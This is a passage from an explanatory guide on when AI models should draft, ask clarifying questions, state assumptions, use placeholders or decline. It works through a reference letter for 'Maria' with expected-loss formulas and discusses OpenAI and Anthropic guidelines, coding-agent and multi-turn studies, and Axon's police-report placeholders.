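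Declining can also be better than asking when the user is present. With the same numbers and L at 10, the user loses an average of 1.5 minutes if the assistant asks and 2 if it declines, so asking is better. With L at 100, the average loss from asking rises to 6 minutes, because 5% of drafts are still wrong and each of those loses the user 100 minutes. The loss from declining stays at 2 minutes, so declining is better. Declining is better here only if the user has a good alternative nearby, such as the label on a medicine bottle. If the assistant declines to write Maria's letter, the user might spend half an hour writing it, and then asking is much better.

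The batch rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rejection rule for machines that read characters and can set doubtful ones aside for special handling, such as inspection by a person. If the loss is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the machine should reject a character when its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − d, which is the rule above with L set to 1. A stricter threshold means fewer misread characters but more rejections of characters the machine would have read correctly, the same trade-off as between under-abstention and over-abstention. Chow's rule is optimal only if the machine has the correct probabilities.

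### Grading that rewards holding back

Rewarding a model for guessing makes it less likely to follow such a rule. Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models keep making confident false statements.

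Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is above t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence.

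If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and restores the usual grading, under which any guess is worth making.

The same incentives apply to the overnight program. Compared with declining, a correct letter saves the clerk two minutes and a wrong one wastes eight. The loss is four times the gain, which matches the penalty for t = 0.8.

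The scheme has no separate score for questions, so a model that replies "How do you know Maria?" would earn the same zero as one that gives up, although the question is far more useful. The right target also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A model that always applied t = 0.75 would send out too many letters with errors that waste a hundred minutes, and hold back too many letters in which a mistake would be harmless. Stating the target in each prompt lets it vary, but then whoever writes the prompt has to know how much a mistake matters.

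OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Abstaining is therefore better than being wrong, but the ranking doesn't specify by how much, so it can't determine when a model should stop guessing.

### What makes a wrong draft expensive

How much time an error wastes depends on whether the user notices it. Suppose it wastes 1 minute if they do and 100 if they don't. If u is the chance that they miss it, the average loss in minutes is L = (1 − u) × 1 + u × 100. If the user misses one error in a hundred, L is about 2 and the threshold for drafting is 0.45. If they miss one in ten, L is about 11 and the threshold is 0.86. So a modest chance of missing an error is enough to change the policy from "always draft" to "ask unless fairly sure".

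This is the main argument for stating an assumption. Doing so lowers u but does not change p. The worst errors in this respect are those the result doesn't show, such as the broken constraints in *AM-Bench*, where the task looked finished.

A signature also raises L, because the signer may have to back up what the letter claims. The same paragraph about Maria's teamwork would do less harm as a sample in a guide to writing references.

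L is also high when an action is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. An assistant can sometimes lower L instead of asking more questions. In one example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, so the user can recover them if the assistant guessed wrong. For the same reason, an assistant with access to the user's email should save Maria's letter as a draft rather than send it.

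### Where the formula falls short

The weakest input is p. The formula takes it as given, but the measures of confidence in the last section were often little better than chance at spotting a question with a false assumption. The expected time lost by drafting depends only on the average value of p, so uncertainty about p is not a problem in itself, but consistently overestimating it is. Suppose a model estimates p at 0.95 when only 60% of its drafts are right. With L at 10, it drafts and loses an average of 4 minutes, compared with 1.5 if it had asked. With L at 100, it loses an average of 40 minutes instead of 6.

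Asking when the assistant should have drafted is a much less harmful mistake. It wastes at most the one minute that the question takes, as long as the answer doesn't make the draft worse. An assistant that doesn't know how far to trust its estimates should therefore lean towards asking as the stakes rise. A developer can also correct the estimates by checking how often users accepted drafts rated 0.9, although this won't reveal errors that the users missed.

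L is also hard to know. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to the output. Someone who types "Write a reference letter for Maria" may have a deadline for a real application or may just be trying out the app. Skipping the question saves the user a minute, but a false reference may harm the nursing school or its patients. If L includes only the user's time, the formula will lead to too many drafts.

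The formula also treats a draft as either right or wrong, but a letter with one bad sentence is still mostly useful. It treats every question as an equal burden, but a third question in a row is probably more annoying than the first, and some users will leave without answering. If a reply is unlikely, asking is little better than declining later. Finally, the formula assumes that the assistant chooses before acting, so it doesn't help an agent that notices missing information only after taking an action such as deleting files.

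### Drafting first or asking first

The best argument for drafting first is that people can correct a draft quickly. If the user is certain to notice a mistake, a wrong draft takes only the time to read it plus the time to answer the question the assistant could have asked at the start. With half a minute for reading and one minute for the answer, L is 1.5 and the threshold falls to about 0.28, so drafting can be worthwhile even when the draft is more likely to be wrong than right. A draft can also show users what they want. Someone who couldn't have described the right tone for Maria's letter may see at once that the draft is too formal.

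Questions also become less useful with repetition. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a user who must confirm many trivial actions may get used to approving everything. Each question then interrupts the user just as much, but the answer contains less information, so q falls towards p. The Model Spec suggests replacing a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct.

The argument for asking first is that many mistakes are hard to notice and take time to find, especially in a long document. If a research report takes 20 minutes to read, a wrong one takes up at least 21 minutes of the user's time, including answering the question, and the threshold rises to about 0.90. Some users will never find the mistake. In the experiment by Wen, Dong and colleagues, for example, some reports answered a slightly different question, and checking their citations would not have revealed this.

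A fluent draft may also change what the user is willing to sign. A manager who would have called Maria "reliable" might leave in "exceptional" because it is already on the page and sounds like a reference letter. If the system had asked about Maria's work, the manager would have given their own judgement.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. Drafting first suits short outputs and choices the user can see in the draft, such as tone, while asking first suits long outputs and private facts that shape the whole text. An assistant can often do both at once, and OpenAI recommends asking while starting on preliminary work where feasible. That works well when the early work will be useful whatever the user answers. An assistant could lay out a standard letter while it asks about Maria's achievements, but it would probably have to discard a letter to a landlord that it finished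 before the user replied.

### OpenAI's default

OpenAI has moved from a rule about when to ask towards one about weighing downsides. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. An assistant talking to a user in real time was supposed to ask rather than guess if the request was markedly unclear. In the February 2025 version, as listed by thezvi, the heading put stating assumptions before asking, and "when necessary" had become "when appropriate". By October 2025 the heading was "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

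The October text nearly states the formula in words. OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from the conversation or from trusted sources such as files and the web, which raises p without taking up the user's time. It should then usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm (high L) or the task is too ambiguous (low p). OpenAI gives less attention to q, the chance that the user's answer will lead to a better result.

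Three of OpenAI's examples show how the default works in a chat. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. If a user asks who is on "the roster of the giants", the assistant should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team. But if its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan, it should answer directly.

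The formula can reproduce these choices. Suppose that reading a wrong answer is twice as bad for the user as answering a question, so that c/L is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.45. A guess that the user means Rochester, New York, passes if 80% of people who ask about Rochester mean that one. A guess about the Giants fails if the three teams are equally likely, since p is only 0.33, but passes once the assistant knows which team the user supports. The percentages are invented, and OpenAI gives none, but they show why two ambiguous questions can call for different responses.

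The example closest to Maria's letter is a request for help with a Valentine's Day card to the user's husband. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI wanted the assistant to ask about memories or the husband's qualities instead of writing a card. According to a note in the later version, "a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation". The rejected card from 2025 has a placeholder for the husband's name, but the other missing details matter more. A user would notice at once that the card is generic, so L is low, perhaps 1.5 minutes. But p is close to zero, well below the threshold of 0.28, so asking is still the better choice. The same reasoning applies to Maria's letter, where errors are also harder to see and have worse consequences.

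OpenAI also treats a bare refusal as a mistake. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name of the medicine. Replying "I can't answer that" or guessing that it looks like ibuprofen would break the guideline.

### Automated use and agents

Clarifying questions are useful only if someone can answer them. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) gave developers an "interactive" setting, on by default, that led the assistant to use a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. When a developer switched it off, the assistant was to return little beyond the requested content. In the October 2025 version, the assistant infers the situation from the request. It assumes it is talking to a person unless the developer or user asks for a fixed data format or gives an instruction such as "just the code". In such automated settings,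 it shouldn't ask clarifying questions and should carry out the request even if it is somewhat ambiguous.

OpenAI illustrates this with a developer who wants Python code translated into JavaScript and nothing else in the output. The developer hasn't specified whether the JavaScript will run in a browser or on a server. The preferred answer assumes Node.js, a server environment, and states this assumption in a code comment, which doesn't break the required format.

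By the batch rule, this default suits most code, because a developer will usually run the translation and see whether it works. If a failure wastes two minutes or less and declining wastes two, the assistant should always attempt the translation. The default works badly for the hospital's 300 letters, where an invented achievement could waste a hundred minutes and p would have to reach 0.98 to justify drafting. Other parts of the Model Spec limit the damage. The advice on questions is a guideline that context can override, whereas the rule against factual errors ranks higher and only explicit instructions can override it. Under that rule, the assistant should leave out inessential details it is unsure about. But Maria's achievements are the main content of the letter, so omitting them leaves very little.

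Developers can make the default safer by giving the model an alternative to answering. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant has one function for answering and another for asking a question. When a user wants code to be "more efficient", the assistant uses the second to ask whether that means time or space. If nobody can reply, the output format can include a way to decline, which OpenAI tells the assistant to use when a proper answer won't fit the format.

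For agents, OpenAI's default is more cautious. If the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise the expected harm from mistakes it can't reverse. It should also agree with the user on what it may do, including how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the assistant lists its plan, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The user can then settle half a dozen assumptions in one reply, which takes much less effort than answering a separate question about each. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own.

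The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its released models don't yet follow the document fully.

### Anthropic's default

Anthropic's written default leans more strongly towards drafting. In the April 16, 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 (*System Prompts*, 2026), Anthropic expects that a user who leaves out minor details usually wants a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as a search or a calendar could supply the detail, Claude should try that before asking. More generally, Claude should address an ambiguous request before asking about it, and avoid asking more than one question per reply.

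Later prompts are shorter on this point. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the English prompts, includes versions from October 30 and November 9. Both omit the section on acting and clarifying but keep the general rule about attempting first, the limit of one question, and the instruction to search with tools before asking the user for personal details such as "my team". The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) also has the general rule and the limit, while the September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the rule but not the limit.

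Removing the section doesn't necessarily mean that Claude now asks more often, because Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model or moved the instruction elsewhere. The published prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, not to the API. Simon Willison, a programmer who compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, points out that the published versions also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools.

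The April rule gives the same result as the formula at both extremes. If only minor details are missing, L is low and Claude should draft, and if an attachment is missing, p is near zero and Claude should ask. Maria's letter falls in between because the missing facts aren't minor, but a model can easily produce a letter without them, so the request may not seem unanswerable. The rule depends on whether Claude can answer and how minor the gap is, but not on what happens if a wrong answer goes unnoticed. The general rule that remains is even less specific. Under it, Claude should attempt even an ambiguous request, with no exception for serious mistakes. Claude could satisfy both this rule and the formula by writing a letter with placeholders, because an attempt doesn't have to include guesses.

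The autumn prompts for Opus 4.7 make an exception for one kind of serious mistake. If a user says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child but gives neither age nor weight, Claude should ask for both, unless the user is a health professional asking for work. Once it has the details, it should look up the dose on the product's label. If it can't search the web or find the label, it should not give a figure from memory, but should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

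When a parent asks for an infant's medicine dose, declining is better than only asking for the missing details. A small error can seriously harm an infant, so L is very high, and a dose recalled from memory is not reliable enough even after the parent has answered. Declining does little harm because the right figure is often printed on the packaging. This exception covers only medicines for children. If a dog owner asks about prednisone without giving the dog's weight, the general rule to attempt an answer first still applies.

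## Asking clarifying questions

An assistant that decides to ask a clarifying question still has to choose what to ask about. The request "Write a reference letter for Maria" leaves out at least six details, and supplying all of them would be almost as much work for the user as writing the letter. The assistant can ask about the few that are worth a question, guess others, and tell the user what it guessed.

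### Uncertainty and expected loss

An obvious rule is to ask about whatever is most uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Suppose the chance that Maria's letter is for a job is 0.5, for a course 0.25, and for a flat 0.25. The entropy of the purpose is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the chance that the user wants a formal tone is 0.9 and a warm one 0.1, the entropy of the tone is 0.47 bits. The purpose has the higher entropy, so by this rule the assistant should ask about it.

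That is the right choice, but entropy doesn't measure how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. Expected loss, which also set the threshold for drafting, includes it. The expected loss from picking the most likely answer is (1 − p_max) × L, where p_max is that answer's probability and L is again the loss from a wrong guess. The table adds two details for which the measures disagree.

| Missing detail | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Cost of a wrong guess (minutes) | Expected loss from guessing (minutes) |
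|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the letter | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Tone | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Closing phrase | 0.25 for each of four | 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Whether the recipient requires its own form | 0.95 no, 0.05 yes | 0.29 | 100 | 5 |

If a question takes the user one minute, asking about the purpose saves four minutes on average, while asking about the tone wastes 0.8 minutes. So the assistant should ask about the purpose and state its assumption about the tone. Ranking the questions by entropy would put the closing phrase first, although the user can change "Kind regards" in a few seconds, and the form last, although a letter in the wrong format could delay Maria's application.

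The answer to one question can change how useful the next one is. A landlord is unlikely to have a form for references, but a nursing school may well have one. If the user says the letter is for nursing school and the chance of a form rises to 0.3, the expected loss from ignoring that possibility rises from 5 minutes to 30. The assistant should ask about the letter's purpose first and then recalculate.

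Sometimes the best guess is a compromise. A letter headed "To whom it may concern" might need 3 minutes of changes whatever its purpose, instead of an average of 5, so asking about the purpose would save only 2 minutes. If only one user in five knows whether the school has a form, asking about it at the start removes an expected loss of one minute, which is no more than the time the question takes.

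The numbers in the table are invented. Maria's achievements don't fit into it because nobody could list the possible answers, but they are clearly worth asking about.

This reasoning is older than chatbots. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, cite work by Horvitz and Paek from 2000 that used expected utility to guide clarification in speech systems. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, list a 2018 method that ranks questions by the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected loss that a perfect answer would remove. They also list studies from 2019 and 2020 of search engines that ask the user a question before showing results. They note that this early work dealt with how to ask and assumed the decision to ask had already been made.

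Their own method scores a question after the user replies, based on how much the reply raises the probability a model gives to the right answer. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This is useful for reinforcement learning, but it requires a known right answer, which Maria's letter doesn't have. Like entropy, it also ignores how harmful a mistake would be.

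### Wording and number

Two questions about the same missing information can get very different answers. For example, a user might say that Maria was a lab technician and wants to go to nursing school, but not what she did well.

- Poor: "Could you tell me more about Maria?"
- Good: "What did Maria do in your lab that suggests she would be a good nurse? One example is enough."

The poor question leaves the user to work out what is missing, and they could fairly reply "She was great." With the good one, the user knows which fact is missing and how much to write.

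A multiple-choice question, such as "Is the letter for a job, a course or a flat?", works well when the missing detail has only a few likely answers. The options should include "something else", because the letter might be for a visa. An open question is better for Maria's achievements. If the assistant offers "hard-working, kind or punctual", the manager may pick whichever sounds plausible, and the letter will again contain generic traits the model supplied for a lab technician.

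A question can also propose a default that the user can confirm in one word, as in "I'll write this for a job application unless it's for something else." This works well when one answer is much more likely than the others and a mistake would be easy to correct. It works badly for private facts, because a user who skips over "I'll say she worked for you for three years" hasn't confirmed that she did.

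The best number of questions depends on how much of the minute goes to the interruption and how much to the answer. If the interruption takes 40 seconds and each answer takes 20, three questions take 100 seconds in one message and 180 in three separate messages. Each question should still save at least the 20 seconds it takes to answer. The one about tone doesn't, since guessing the tone loses only 12 seconds on average. For Maria, one message could ask what the letter is for and what she did especially well. A separate message makes sense when the wording of a question depends on an earlier answer.

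An interface can make clarifying questions less disruptive. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a two-column layout for a health assistant, with the current answer on the right and clarifying questions on the left, under the user's messages. Users can read the current answer and decide whether responding to the questions would improve it.

The assistant should stop asking questions when no remaining gap has an expected loss large enough to justify another one. It should also stop when the user replies "I don't know" or "just write it", and address the remaining gaps within the draft.

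### What coding agents gain by asking

The most detailed measurements of what questions achieve come from programming, where tests can check the result. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from 500 real problem reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a fault in existing software. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary without the important details. The agents then worked under three conditions:

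- with the full report and no questions;
- with only the summary and no questions;
- with the summary and a simulated user, whom the agent had to question.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full report and a list of the files that needed changing, and it replied "I don't have that information" if neither contained the answer.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions, with an improvement of up to 74% over working from the summary alone, but none fully made up for the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of theirs, but DeepSeek-V2 reached only 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Asking also added steps for Claude Sonnet 4, which took an average of 75 with questions and 65 without.

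These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. The prompt told the agents that the user had hidden details and required them to ask. The simulated user was always available and cooperative. The summaries also left out more than real users tend to, especially code and error messages.

In a second experiment, the agents received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged asking.

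| Model and encouragement | Asked when the report was complete | Failed to ask when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 both more willing to ask and more selective. Llama asked almost every time, whether it needed to or not. Qwen never asked unless the team required it to, but its questions then drew out as much information as any other model's. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones may ask at very different rates.

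### Answers spread over several messages

A clarifying question splits the user's instructions across at least two messages, and models follow split instructions less well. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user then gave 15 models at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, database queries and summaries. In one maths problem, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

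Performance fell by an average of 39% when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Across ten runs of each task per model, the score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile) more than doubled.

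Early answers seem to be a large part of the problem. In the maths and code tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Each conversation received the score of its best attempt (Laban and colleagues, 2026, conference version), so the models that answered early had more tries and still did worse. Nobody assigned the models to answer early or late, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But the transcripts show a likely mechanism, in which the model fills the gaps with assumptions and keeps building on them after the user has supplied the facts. Final answers were also 20–300% longer than those the models wrote from a complete instruction.

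This weakens the case for drafting first. The last section covered only the time a user loses to a wrong draft, but the draft also stays in the conversation and may make the next one worse. If the assistant wrongly guesses that Maria is applying for an office job, its corrected draft for nursing school may still praise her for meeting deadlines.

Newer models have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 on maths problems in which the user also revised the details or changed the task. Accuracy fell steadily with each change.

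Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a larger gap in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained all the details and 55.4% when they were spread over several. These figures aren't comparable with Laban's because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply. The loss also depended heavily on the task, with GPT-5.6 Luna falling from 96% to 93% on code but from 87% to 41% on choosing the right software commands.

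Chen and colleagues then added two messages in which the user asked about a requirement without changing it. Average accuracy fell further, to 51.0%. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 47.4%, and the rejected detail appeared in about 60% of the new errors. The extra messages came from the user, so these results don't directly measure the harm from an assistant's questions, but they are a reason to keep the exchange short.

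Committing to wrong answers during a conversation also harms accuracy on video tasks. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave 18 models clues about a video one message at a time. On tasks a model could solve from one complete message, accuracy was 75.3% when the model had committed to no wrong answers earlier in the conversation and 34.6% when it had committed to four or more. Harder tasks probably produce more of these wrong answers, which would explain part of the difference.

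Restating the instructions helps. On four of Laban's tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction, 59.1 with it spread over several messages, and 76.6 when the user then repeated everything in a final message. Laban and colleagues call this unrealistic because software can't identify the last message in advance. An assistant that has just asked a question has an easier task, because it can wait for the reply and combine it with the request into one instruction, such as "Write a reference letter for Maria, my lab technician for three years, who is applying to nursing school."

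Starting a new conversation from that instruction may work even better because it removes the old guesses. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list at the start. However, the combined instruction must leave nothing out, and a model that writes it could introduce new mistakes. Developers can also train away much of the weakness. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the loss.

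### How often assistants ask, and what users think of it

In everyday use, assistants rarely ask clarifying questions. Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label each message in samples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants clarified in 2% of their messages and the users in 6%. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, for instance by asking for JavaScript after receiving Python, and reworded their request in another 5%.

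Shaikh and colleagues summarise this as language models clarifying a third as often as humans, but the humans in that comparison are the users. In MultiWOZ, a dataset in which people played the part of the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages. Unlike the language models, they rarely gave more than the user had asked for (5% of messages, compared with 45%), and their users had to correct them much less often (3%). The comparison is rough because the MultiWOZ tasks are different from the requests people type into a chatbot, but it suggests that the number of questions is a poor target. Both may ask few questions, the human assistant because the task is clear and the chatbot because it guesses.

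Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of first user replies dealt with a misunderstanding, but after one such reply, the next did too 30% of the time. A clarifying question at the start could prevent several corrections, although some conversations are probably just harder than others.

Wen and colleagues found that deep research agents often failed to recognise that a question lacked important details, and that even when they noticed the gap, they often carried on without asking. Their searches then drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training.

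Users seem to accept clarifying questions, at least in experiments. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who got a response without being asked any. They did not find the responses significantly more useful (5.6 versus 5.4 on a seven-point scale) or easier to evaluate, and they trusted the assistant about as much.

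They also felt less need to double-check the response. Responses that broke one of the requirements scored only 0.35 points lower for usefulness than correct ones, so some participants may have missed the mistake or not minded it. A manager who has answered three questions about Maria may read the letter less carefully, and could then sign it with a mistake that the questions didn't cover.

### How questions go wrong

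A developer can spot most bad questions in the conversation logs.

| Failure | Example | What it looks like in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what the user already said | "How long did Maria work for you?" after the user wrote "three years" | The user repeats an earlier message |
| Asking what a search could settle | "What is the nursing school's address?" | The answer is on a page or in a file the assistant could open |
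| Asking vaguely | "Can you give me more context?" | The reply contains nothing that the letter could use |
| Sending a questionnaire | Twelve questions before the first line of the letter | Users leave or answer only the first few |
| Ignoring the answer | The letter addresses "future employers" after the user said "nursing school" | The draft contradicts the reply or would have been the same without it |

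Unnecessary questions waste time and can make the final answer worse. Li, Wu and Meng prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to ask a clarifying question before every answer about a set of financial documents, although about 84% of the requests were already clear. The model's score, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 to 0.18. When a different prompt let the model choose whether to ask, the score rose to 0.48, but it asked questions on 41% of the clear requests and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

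*Ambig-SWE* describes several other failures by coding agents. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where a piece of code was located, though all the agents could read the code. Llama 3.1 asked whether there were "any known workarounds", and the simulated user didn't know. DeepSeek-V2's questions were often too technical for the person reporting the fault. By contrast, the two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked about the behaviour the user had seen, such as which method failed.

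Searching first also kept the number of questions down. Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but the answers they received added almost the same amount to the summary (0.171 and 0.179 on Vijayvargiya and colleagues' measure). Llama asked only 2.6, and the answers it received added much less (0.101).

Ignoring the user's answer is the worst of these failures, because the user has done extra work for nothing. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of problems when it had obtained the file locations and 55% when it had not. It may have asked for locations on harder problems, but the other five models all did better when they had the locations.

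*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on conversations about financial documents and examined the decision to ask separately from the use of the reply. The models quickly got better at deciding when to ask. The main remaining source of error was the final answer, which required combining the user's reply with the rest of the conversation. A developer who counts only how often an assistant asks would miss these errors. A more direct check is to give the assistant two different replies to the same question, such as "nursing school" and "a flat", and see whether the resulting letters differ where they should.

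## Marking what is missing in drafts and forms

Users don't always answer every question. Suppose an assistant asks what Maria's letter is for and what she did well, and the user replies, "She was my lab technician for three years, and it's for nursing school. Just write it." The assistant has no achievement to describe, so it can either invent one or mark where one is missing.

### Three drafts of the same letter

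The draft with invented facts reads best:

> Maria worked in my laboratory as a technician for three years. She redesigned our labelling system, which halved our errors, and she had a gift for calming patients before blood tests. I recommend her to your nursing programme without reservation.

The user supplied the three years, and the model added the labelling system, the patients and the words "without reservation". The letter doesn't show which details the model added, so the user has to check every clause from memory.

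A draft with stated assumptions lists the guesses in a note above the letter:

> *I have assumed that you supervised Maria, that she handled patient samples, and that the school accepts an ordinary letter.*
>
> I supervised Maria for three years as a technician in my laboratory. She handled patient samples, which takes the care and accuracy that nursing also requires. I recommend her for your nursing programme.

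The user can check these three guesses in a few seconds. But the letter is weak because it doesn't mention an achievement. The assistant would have had to assume one.

A draft with placeholders leaves that sentence to the user:

> Maria [surname] worked in my laboratory as a technician for three years. [One thing Maria did in your lab that suggests she would be a good nurse.] I recommend her to your nursing programme. [Your name and position]

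This is the best of the three for Maria, since only the user knows the missing facts and the letter is of little use without them. It would also suit the hospital's overnight program, because the managers could fill in the gaps the next morning.

Assumptions and placeholders have different consequences when the user overlooks them. Suppose an assistant drafts a letter about Maria to a nursing school, guesses that she handled patient samples, and states that assumption in a note above the letter. If the guess is wrong and the user copies only the letter into an email, the school can't tell. A placeholder such as "[One thing Maria did in your lab...]" would be copied along with the letter. The school would think less of the sender, but it would know that something was missing and could ask for it. An assistant should therefore state assumptions about things that it can probably guess and the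 user can easily correct, and leave placeholders for private facts.

Placeholders can also be useless. "[Add details]" is as vague as "Could you tell me more about Maria?", and a letter with twelve placeholders still leaves the user twelve questions to answer.

### Placeholders in police reports

The best-documented use of placeholders is in police work. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a program that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Where the audio lacks necessary information, the draft contains a statement in square brackets that begins with "INSERT".

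A sample draft about a traffic stop for speeding near a school, in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, contains seven placeholders. One reads "[INSERT method of speed determination]". The officer should know this, and a court may need it. Another is for "any additional actions taken after the warning was given". There may have been none, in which case the officer can rightly delete the placeholder. But an officer in a hurry could also delete it when there were further actions, and the finished report would look the same. Entering something like "No further action" when there were none would distinguish the two cases.

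A placeholder's wording can also suggest an answer. The sample has a placeholder for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation", which presupposes that the officer had a justification. An officer who gave the choice no thought at the time could easily write a plausible reason afterwards.

To catch forgotten placeholders, the program rejects any report that still contains one. Police Magazine reported at the product's launch that officers had to fill in each placeholder but could remove it instead of supplying the information. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that officers can quickly delete them.

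Axon offers police departments two further safeguards, both optional. One requires the officer to change a minimum percentage of the words in the draft, set between 10 and 40%. Deleting a placeholder doesn't count towards this total, but replacing it with new text does. Deleting or moving other words also counts, so an officer with a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold could delete every placeholder, cut 40 words of accurate description and submit the report.

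The other safeguard inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting. Removing them shows that somebody looked through the text, but not that they checked details such as the speed limit. According to Westword, the police in Arvada and Westminster, Colorado, switched the feature off, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge use it.

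Evidence on the finished reports is mixed, and none of it isolates the effect of placeholders. Axon had experts rate 59 reports written with its Draft One program and 59 written without it. It found no significant difference in completeness (3.83 against 3.73 out of 5), although the Draft One reports scored higher for terminology and coherence. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes such tools, describes an independent experiment in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 came from Draft One. They rated the Draft One reports no better overall and less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The officers hadn't seen the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate the reports seemed.

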